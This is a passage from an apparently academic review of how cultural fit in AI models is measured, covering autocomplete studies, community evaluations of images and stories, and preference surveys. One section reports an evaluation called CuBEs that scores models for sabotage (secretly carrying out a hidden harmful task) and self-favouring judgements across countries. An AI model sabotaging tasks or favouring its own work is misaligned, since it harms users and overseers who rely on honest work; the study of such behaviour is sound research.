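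Counting still requires a demographic proxy. Researchers have to decide whose gifts to count, and they usually define the group by other means, such as ethnic identity.

Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin object that evolutionary models leave out power and history. The objection is serious for models that treat ideas like competing genes, but less so for Sperber's approach, as his fieldwork among the Dorzé of southern Ethiopia shows. Around 1970, the Dorzé blamed most misfortunes on broken taboos and few on sorcery. Diviners identified the taboo, often by reading the entrails of a sacrificed animal, and their choice of taboo could help settle a family quarrel. When a man called Albazo made a sacrifice, the diviners found that his mother had insulted him. She had done so because he bought clothes for his wife and none for her.

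After Marxists took power in 1974, many senior men, including most of the diviners who read entrails, were accused of being "bourgeois". Diagnoses shifted from taboos towards sorcery, although the new ideology rejected both as superstition. A researcher who counted diagnoses would see this shift but would need the political history to explain it.

### When the model is part of the culture

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a mass of detail to something simple. A buyer can act on a price without knowing how the product was made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

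Shalizi (2025), one of the four, describes the process much as Sperber does. Ideas can pass between minds only through an external form, such as speech or writing, and a cultural technology changes how they pass. A chatbot's draft is another public production that people can read, copy and alter. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), AI may increasingly mediate the creation, transmission and selection of culture.

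Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models are not agents, and the later paper *AI as Social Technology* calls the opposite view a category error. This part of the argument is less convincing now that companies build agents on top of the same models. The point about culture still holds, since an agent that writes and sends a wedding invitation also passes on a way of writing one.

Models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, so Farrell and colleagues worry that models could make culture more uniform. A researcher could measure this effect in, for example, the wedding invitations of a town where people begin them in five equally common ways. The chance that two random invitations begin alike is the sum of the squared shares, 5 × 0.2², or 20%. If a chatbot usually suggests one of the five openings, and half of the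 people who would have used the other four switch to it, its share rises to 60% and the others fall to 10% each. The chance of a match then doubles to 40%. Farrell and colleagues also see an opportunity to increase variety, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate one another.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, try to join the two accounts of culture. They accept that culture consists of shared meanings, but they measure it with embeddings, which place words, images or behaviour near others that occur in similar contexts. On this view, a group has a distinct culture to the extent that its members lie close together in the embedding space and far from everyone else. Researchers can then use data to test whether a nation, a company or a circle of friends is the right unit.

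That would be better than choosing countries by default. But closeness in an embedding can be misleading, because the embedding could easily pick up surface details, such as the names that Feng and colleagues had to mask.

Guilbeault and colleagues also describe an "uncertainty principle" for AI. The more precisely researchers can measure a culture with these models, they argue, the less reliably they can predict how it will change, because people use the same models to write, search and decide, and this can change the culture. The same problem could affect studies of cultural alignment. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ended in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. If Jordanians' answers in a later wave are closer to a model's, the developer may have improved the model, or Jordanians may have changed, possibly in part because of chatbots.

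### What each theory would accept as a measurement

Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot helps people in Chennai decline dinner invitations. The table shows what they might do under each theory.

| | Culture as interaction | Culture as transmission |
|---|---|---|
| What they record | Real exchanges, including who is involved and what happened before | How many people use each kind of refusal, and how the numbers change |
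| A good result | Hosts take the chatbot's refusals as the users intended | The refusals vary about as much as people's own |
| A bad result | A host takes a polite phrase as sarcasm | One common phrase crowds out the others |
| The hardest part | Comparing many groups | Deciding when two refusals are the same |

Neither theory supports marking one refusal as the correct answer for Chennai. Someone who counts variants would treat the shared answer key that researchers look for with cultural consensus theory as a special case, in which nearly everyone holds the same variant. In Zhou and colleagues' view, whether an answer is correct depends on the situation.

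Researchers who follow their approach can still use numbers. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares how people and language models rate the social attributes that different spellings suggest. This measures indexical meaning directly but only partly, because the researchers didn't ask the models to consider the reader's age or background, and a spelling may suggest different things to different readers.

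The theories conflict most over whether a form counts as the same thing in different situations. If one of Chun's students puts on a foreign accent for her parents and later to mock a classmate, a program that counts accents will record two uses of one variant, but Zhou and colleagues would call them two different acts. Sperber and Claidière partly agree, since they think some rituals spread widely because each participant can interpret them in their own way. Counting who attends would not capture those interpretations.

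The theories also disagree about how to identify groups. Counting variants requires defining the population first, whereas Zhou and colleagues suggest finding groups in the data, from how people align themselves with one another. In an online forum, for example, researchers could use votes and the labels users choose for themselves. This could reveal groups that no census lists, but only among people who use the forum.

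In the Chennai study, researchers could combine the approaches by asking each host what a refusal meant and then counting meanings instead of phrases. They would learn whether "maybe next time" conveys a real wish to meet as often when the chatbot writes it as when a friend does. This method takes more effort than counting phrases, and it works only if hosts and guests mostly agree on what a refusal meant.

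## Studies with users and communities

A situated study examines a model in a setting where people use it, for example by asking hosts in Chennai how they took a chatbot's refusals. In their 2024 survey, Adilazuarda and colleagues identified the lack of such studies as a gap. Other researchers have since observed people writing with a model's help, asked communities to judge pictures and stories generated by models, and surveyed people about what they want from AI. Most of these studies are small, but unlike benchmark scores, they can show how a cultural mismatch affects people.

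### Writing about Diwali with autocomplete

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a randomized experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a celebrity, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

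To measure convergence, the researchers turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of assisted texts would be more alike than a random unassisted pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the suggestions had no effect.

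A simple program trained to guess the writer's country was 90.6% accurate on texts written without suggestions and 83.5% accurate on texts written with them. On the emails alone, which didn't mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%, so the suggestions removed most of what had distinguished Indian emails from American ones.

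The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat the 2,784 comparisons between unassisted texts as independent, though they came from only 53 people. The email result is also based on only 118 emails.

#### Who moved towards whom

Any shared assistant would make two groups write more alike. GPT-4o supplied 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one, and texts also became more similar within each country. Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other to find the direction of the change. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing towards Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, and part of the difference between them could come from Indians accepting more suggestions.

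Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of the direction of change. Indians used a less varied vocabulary than Americans when neither group had suggestions. Their variety rose to the American level with suggestions, while the Americans' variety didn't change.

The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people described their favourites than on which favourites they chose. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed (3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them). One text about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. Another, written with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with family gatherings, gifts and warmth, which would also suit Christmas.

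The experiment didn't measure how bosses would react to the emails or ask the Indian writers whether the texts still sounded like them. Participants were paid a flat $2, which gave them a reason to accept any suggestion that saved time. Someone writing to a grandmother might accept fewer. Even so, within a few minutes the Indian writers were describing festivals less in their own way, although nobody had asked them to write like Americans.

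A second claim in the paper, that Americans benefited more, is much weaker. Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. The claim depends on a measure that divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Someone who accepts two suggestions scores twice as high as someone who writes at the same speed and accepts four, even if the suggestions helped neither of them.

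### Tasks that only look neutral

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tasks few people would consider tests of culture, such as writing a leave request, carry cultural assumptions. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, so a grader who rewards getting to the point would mark down a good Korean email.

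The same applies to tests of general ability. Oh and colleagues cite an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025) of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The analysis found that 28% of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that taking this into account can change how models rank. An MMLU score reported as a measure of general ability therefore partly reflects knowledge of particular cultures.

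Culture also affects how people rate answers. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A company comparing average ratings from Tokyo and Chicago might conclude that its chatbot served Japanese users worse, when the two groups had only used the scale differently.

Some problems appear only in conversation. A Korean forum user, who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant, felt a bit offended when it started replying to informal Korean in the same style. Oh et al. describe a "cultural prompt engineering tax", the extra work people do when their normal way of writing doesn't suit the model, such as telling it which language to reply in.

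This position paper has no experiment to show how often these problems occur or how much they matter. The MMLU figure also implies that 72% of the questions don't need such knowledge. Checking every task for cultural assumptions is reasonable, but many checks will find little. People who live with the custom are the most likely to notice a problem, which is a good reason to ask them.

### What people notice in pictures of home

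*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applied Geertz's idea of thick description to images that a model generated from text prompts. The 37 participants came from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each wrote prompts about their own culture, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results individually before discussing them in four-hour workshops.

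The researchers sorted the comments into five kinds:

- **Incorrectness:** The model couldn't draw the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure.
- **Missingness:** Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach, and railway stations and post offices were absent too.
- **Specificity:** An Indian participant recognised a sari as Marathi, where another viewer might see only a sari.
- **Coherence:** A picture of the Sinhalese new year combined Tamil clothes with lanterns that looked Chinese. Another showed people boating at a Sikh temple, which a participant said nobody does.
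- **Connotation:** Every man in a set of Pakistani pictures had a beard, which participants linked to Western stereotypes.

An accuracy score captures the first kind well but can miss the others. The clothes, lanterns and beards might each be accurate. Missingness and some connotations also appear only across a set of pictures, since one picture without a beach is not a mistake. A researcher who scores images one at a time can't detect them.

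Participants also disagreed about what a good picture would show. One Pakistani participant wanted women in traditional clothes because most women dress that way in the bazaar. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". A Kashmiri woman said that adding headscarves, which might count as diversity elsewhere, only showed more of the majority where she lived. Averaging the participants' ratings would hide their reasons for disagreeing.

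Qadri and colleagues recruited participants through local partners' networks and don't claim that the five kinds apply elsewhere. They also didn't count how often each problem occurred, so a developer can't tell from the study which to fix first. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), an earlier study of image models in South Asia, reports similar absences. Participants in India found that the models handled the majority culture better than regional celebrations, and a prompt for Rajwadi Holi, a regional version of the spring festival, failed completely.

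These findings may not carry over to text, because an image model has to draw details, such as a character's clothes, that a writer can leave out. For *TALES* (2025), researchers in India asked people about stories that GPT-4 had written for someone from their city or region, and grouped the misrepresentations into seven themes. Only 9 people joined the focus groups and 15 completed the surveys, all from an academic institution.

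### Five African communities judge illustrated stories

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied text and images together. They generated 199 four-part illustrated stories about living with diabetes, set in five communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Nineteen members of these communities practised on 20 stories and then judged about 40 each. They highlighted words and parts of images that did or didn't fit, and scored each story from 0 to 100. The members from each community then met for three two-hour discussions, including one on the stories they disagreed about.

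Some mistakes were factual. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food, and *sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories. Other mistakes involved manners or tone. A Xichangana participant objected to a character wearing a hat to a hospital appointment, because this would be disrespectful, and another found the Portuguese too Brazilian.

Participants marked 86% of the highlighted text and 74% of the highlighted image regions as fitting their culture, but these figures alone would give too favourable a picture because participants could not highlight what was missing. In the discussions, people from several communities complained that some stories had almost no local detail. An AmaXhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". A program that counted correct cultural references would also miss this problem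 unless it checked for references that readers expected.

#### Can a model replace the judges?

Ochieng and colleagues gave five language models the same scoring instructions. The table compares agreement among the human judges with the correlation between each model's scores and the average human score.

| Community | Agreement among people (1 is perfect) | Correlation between models and people |
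|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

The models did very well on Luo stories and poorly on AmaXhosa ones. People agreed with one another about equally in both communities, so human disagreement can't explain the difference. None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant, but with about 40 stories, a correlation needed to reach roughly 0.47 to pass the researchers' strict test. The models' output may therefore have contained some useful information about AmaXhosa stories, though not enough to replace people.

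People gave the Xichangana stories an average score of 24.5, and the models scored them 35 to 45 points higher. A developer who used only the models would have thought these stories were fairly good. If a few local people scored some of the stories, she could correct for the gap by subtracting about 40 points from the models' scores. The models' ranking of the stories would still match people's ranking only moderately.

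The study had three or four judges per community, all aged 18 to 44. It didn't test whether readers learned more about diabetes from the stories that felt right. Getting the customs right may not make a patient more likely to follow a story's advice.

### Who decides what to test

In most of these studies, researchers chose the task and asked community members to react. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, involved community members earlier. The researchers first interviewed five Indian civil-society health organisations about what people ask and what could go wrong. Four of the organisations already ran chatbots. Fifteen paid workers then drew on their own lives to write health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and judged three models' answers. The organisations also helped write the scoring criteria.

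This brings in questions that a medical exam leaves out, such as those shaped by stigma or family pressure. But the workers were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had been to university. An older villager who has never used a chatbot might ask about the same illness in different words. The organisations know such people but speak on their behalf. Hamna and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave stable scores within a narrow range, while people's scores varied more and depended more on language and small factual differences.

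Who pays for a test can also limit what it covers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three evaluation projects involving African researchers and finds that only one introduced risks defined from African contexts. Kenya contributed tasks about fraud and phishing to that project, but others had set the scoring and the categories of harm. Masakhane, an African research community, designed another of the projects, the Uhura benchmark, but its tests were translated from English. The project also relied on free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider.

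Microsoft researchers led the study of African stories and helped design the Indian health test, and Google researchers ran the workshops on images. These ties don't make the results wrong, and all three projects published unflattering findings about AI systems. The greater risk is that communities can test only what a company's interface exposes, and only while the company funds the work.

### What people want from AI

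A community might also want a different kind of system. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imagined future system, such as an AI that manages a home or helps a team, and rated how important it was to control that system and to feel connected to it. Participants then made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI, such as one without emotions and one with them.

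| | European American | African American | Chinese | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Choices of the more active AI | 24% | 36% | 68% | 33% |

The last column is the same kind of measure as the between-country share. Differences between groups account for a third of the variation in how active people want AI to be, which is a lot by the standards of research on values. The groups' ratings of control overlap heavily, and Chinese participants still rated it well above the middle of the scale, so the survey doesn't justify a company giving Chinese users less control.

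A habit of choosing middle ratings might explain the result for control, since 3.72 is closer to the midpoint than 4.21. But it can't explain the result for connection, where the Chinese average is on the other side of the midpoint and further from it than the European American one. Each of the nine choices had only two options, so there was no midpoint to choose.

The Chinese participants were also younger and had higher relative incomes than the European Americans, and more of them were men (70% compared with 46%). The groups' answers still differed after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But the survey asked about imagined systems, so it doesn't show how people behave with real ones, or whether someone who likes the idea of an AI with feelings would still like it after using one.

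### Simulated users in 12 countries

Recruiting people in every country is expensive, so *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) simulates them. It adapts Bloom, a testing system from Anthropic. One language model works out what a risky behaviour would look like, another writes scenarios, a third plays the user, and a fourth scores the conversation from 1 (the behaviour is absent) to 10 (strongly present). The study tests 13 models for six behaviours, with scenarios set in 12 countries or in no named country. All conversations are in English.

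The table gives some of the largest gaps. "Sabotage" here means carrying out a hidden harmful task that the tester has assigned.

| Model and behaviour | No country | Average of 12 countries | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | 6.06 (5.32 to 6.78) |
| Kimi K2, sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | 3.65 (0.98 to 6.22) |
| GPT-4o, stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | 2.56 (0.49 to 4.29) |
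| GPT-5.4, favouring its own work | 4.11 | 6.40 | 2.29 (−0.11 to 4.53) |

Claude showed strong political bias when tested without a country but little when tested in the 12 countries. Kimi and GPT-4o looked safer in the test without a country than in the tests with one.

These are the most striking of 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and each score with no country specified comes from only nine conversations, so some of the gaps would probably shrink in a repeat. The topics also changed with the country. When no country was specified, the political scenarios involved divisions between American conservatives and progressives, while non-Western scenarios raised religion and colonial history. Claude may take sides in American disputes but not in Egyptian ones, or the judge may miss bias in Egyptian politics. Comparing the score with no country specified to the American score alone would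 help, because the disputes would be similar.

To check the automated judges, Ayad and colleagues had 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, label 31 short scenarios each. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored the main experiment, agreed with the majority label from each country 67.7% of the time. The judge models' labels also varied less between countries than people's did, which the researchers describe as flattening cultural differences. For instance, the human labelers in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotyping than those elsewhere.

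Some of this human variation may come from the scenarios, which a model had rewritten for each country. In the Philippine version of one question, a user blamed an illness on *usog*, a folk belief, while people in other countries would have judged a different story. With only five people choosing among three labels, one person changing their mind could also change the majority.

CuBEs is an inexpensive way to find where a test might give misleading results. It can't replace the people it imitates, because the Nigerian user in these conversations is simulated by a language model. If that model leaves out the same details as the model being tested, the omission won't show up in the conversation or the score.

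### The price of asking people

The African study needed about 30 hours of group discussion for five communities, in addition to the individual judging. At the same rate, covering the 90 societies in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms would take 540 hours, and would still include only about four people from each. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between covering more societies and learning more about each one.

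Small groups also put pressure on informants to speak for people they don't know. In the Pakistani workshop on images, a participant from Skardu, in the north, said that people there celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, with egg-breaking contests over ten days. Another described music and sport, and a third had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. A researcher who had invited only the third could have wrongly concluded that Pakistanis don't celebrate it. Talking together let the participants correct one another, but a confident speaker can sway a group. It therefore helps that both Qadri's and Ochieng's teams collected individual judgements first.

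Comparing the results across places is harder still. The Xichangana stories' score of 24.5 doesn't prove that the models served this community worst, because its stories were the only ones in Portuguese and its judges may have been stricter. Asking people to choose between two stories would avoid some of this difficulty. If 80% of Luo judges but only 50% of Xichangana judges preferred a new model's stories to the old model's, the developer would know which community had gained from the update, even if the two groups use a 100-point scale differently. The developer would still have to ask each group whether the stories were any good.
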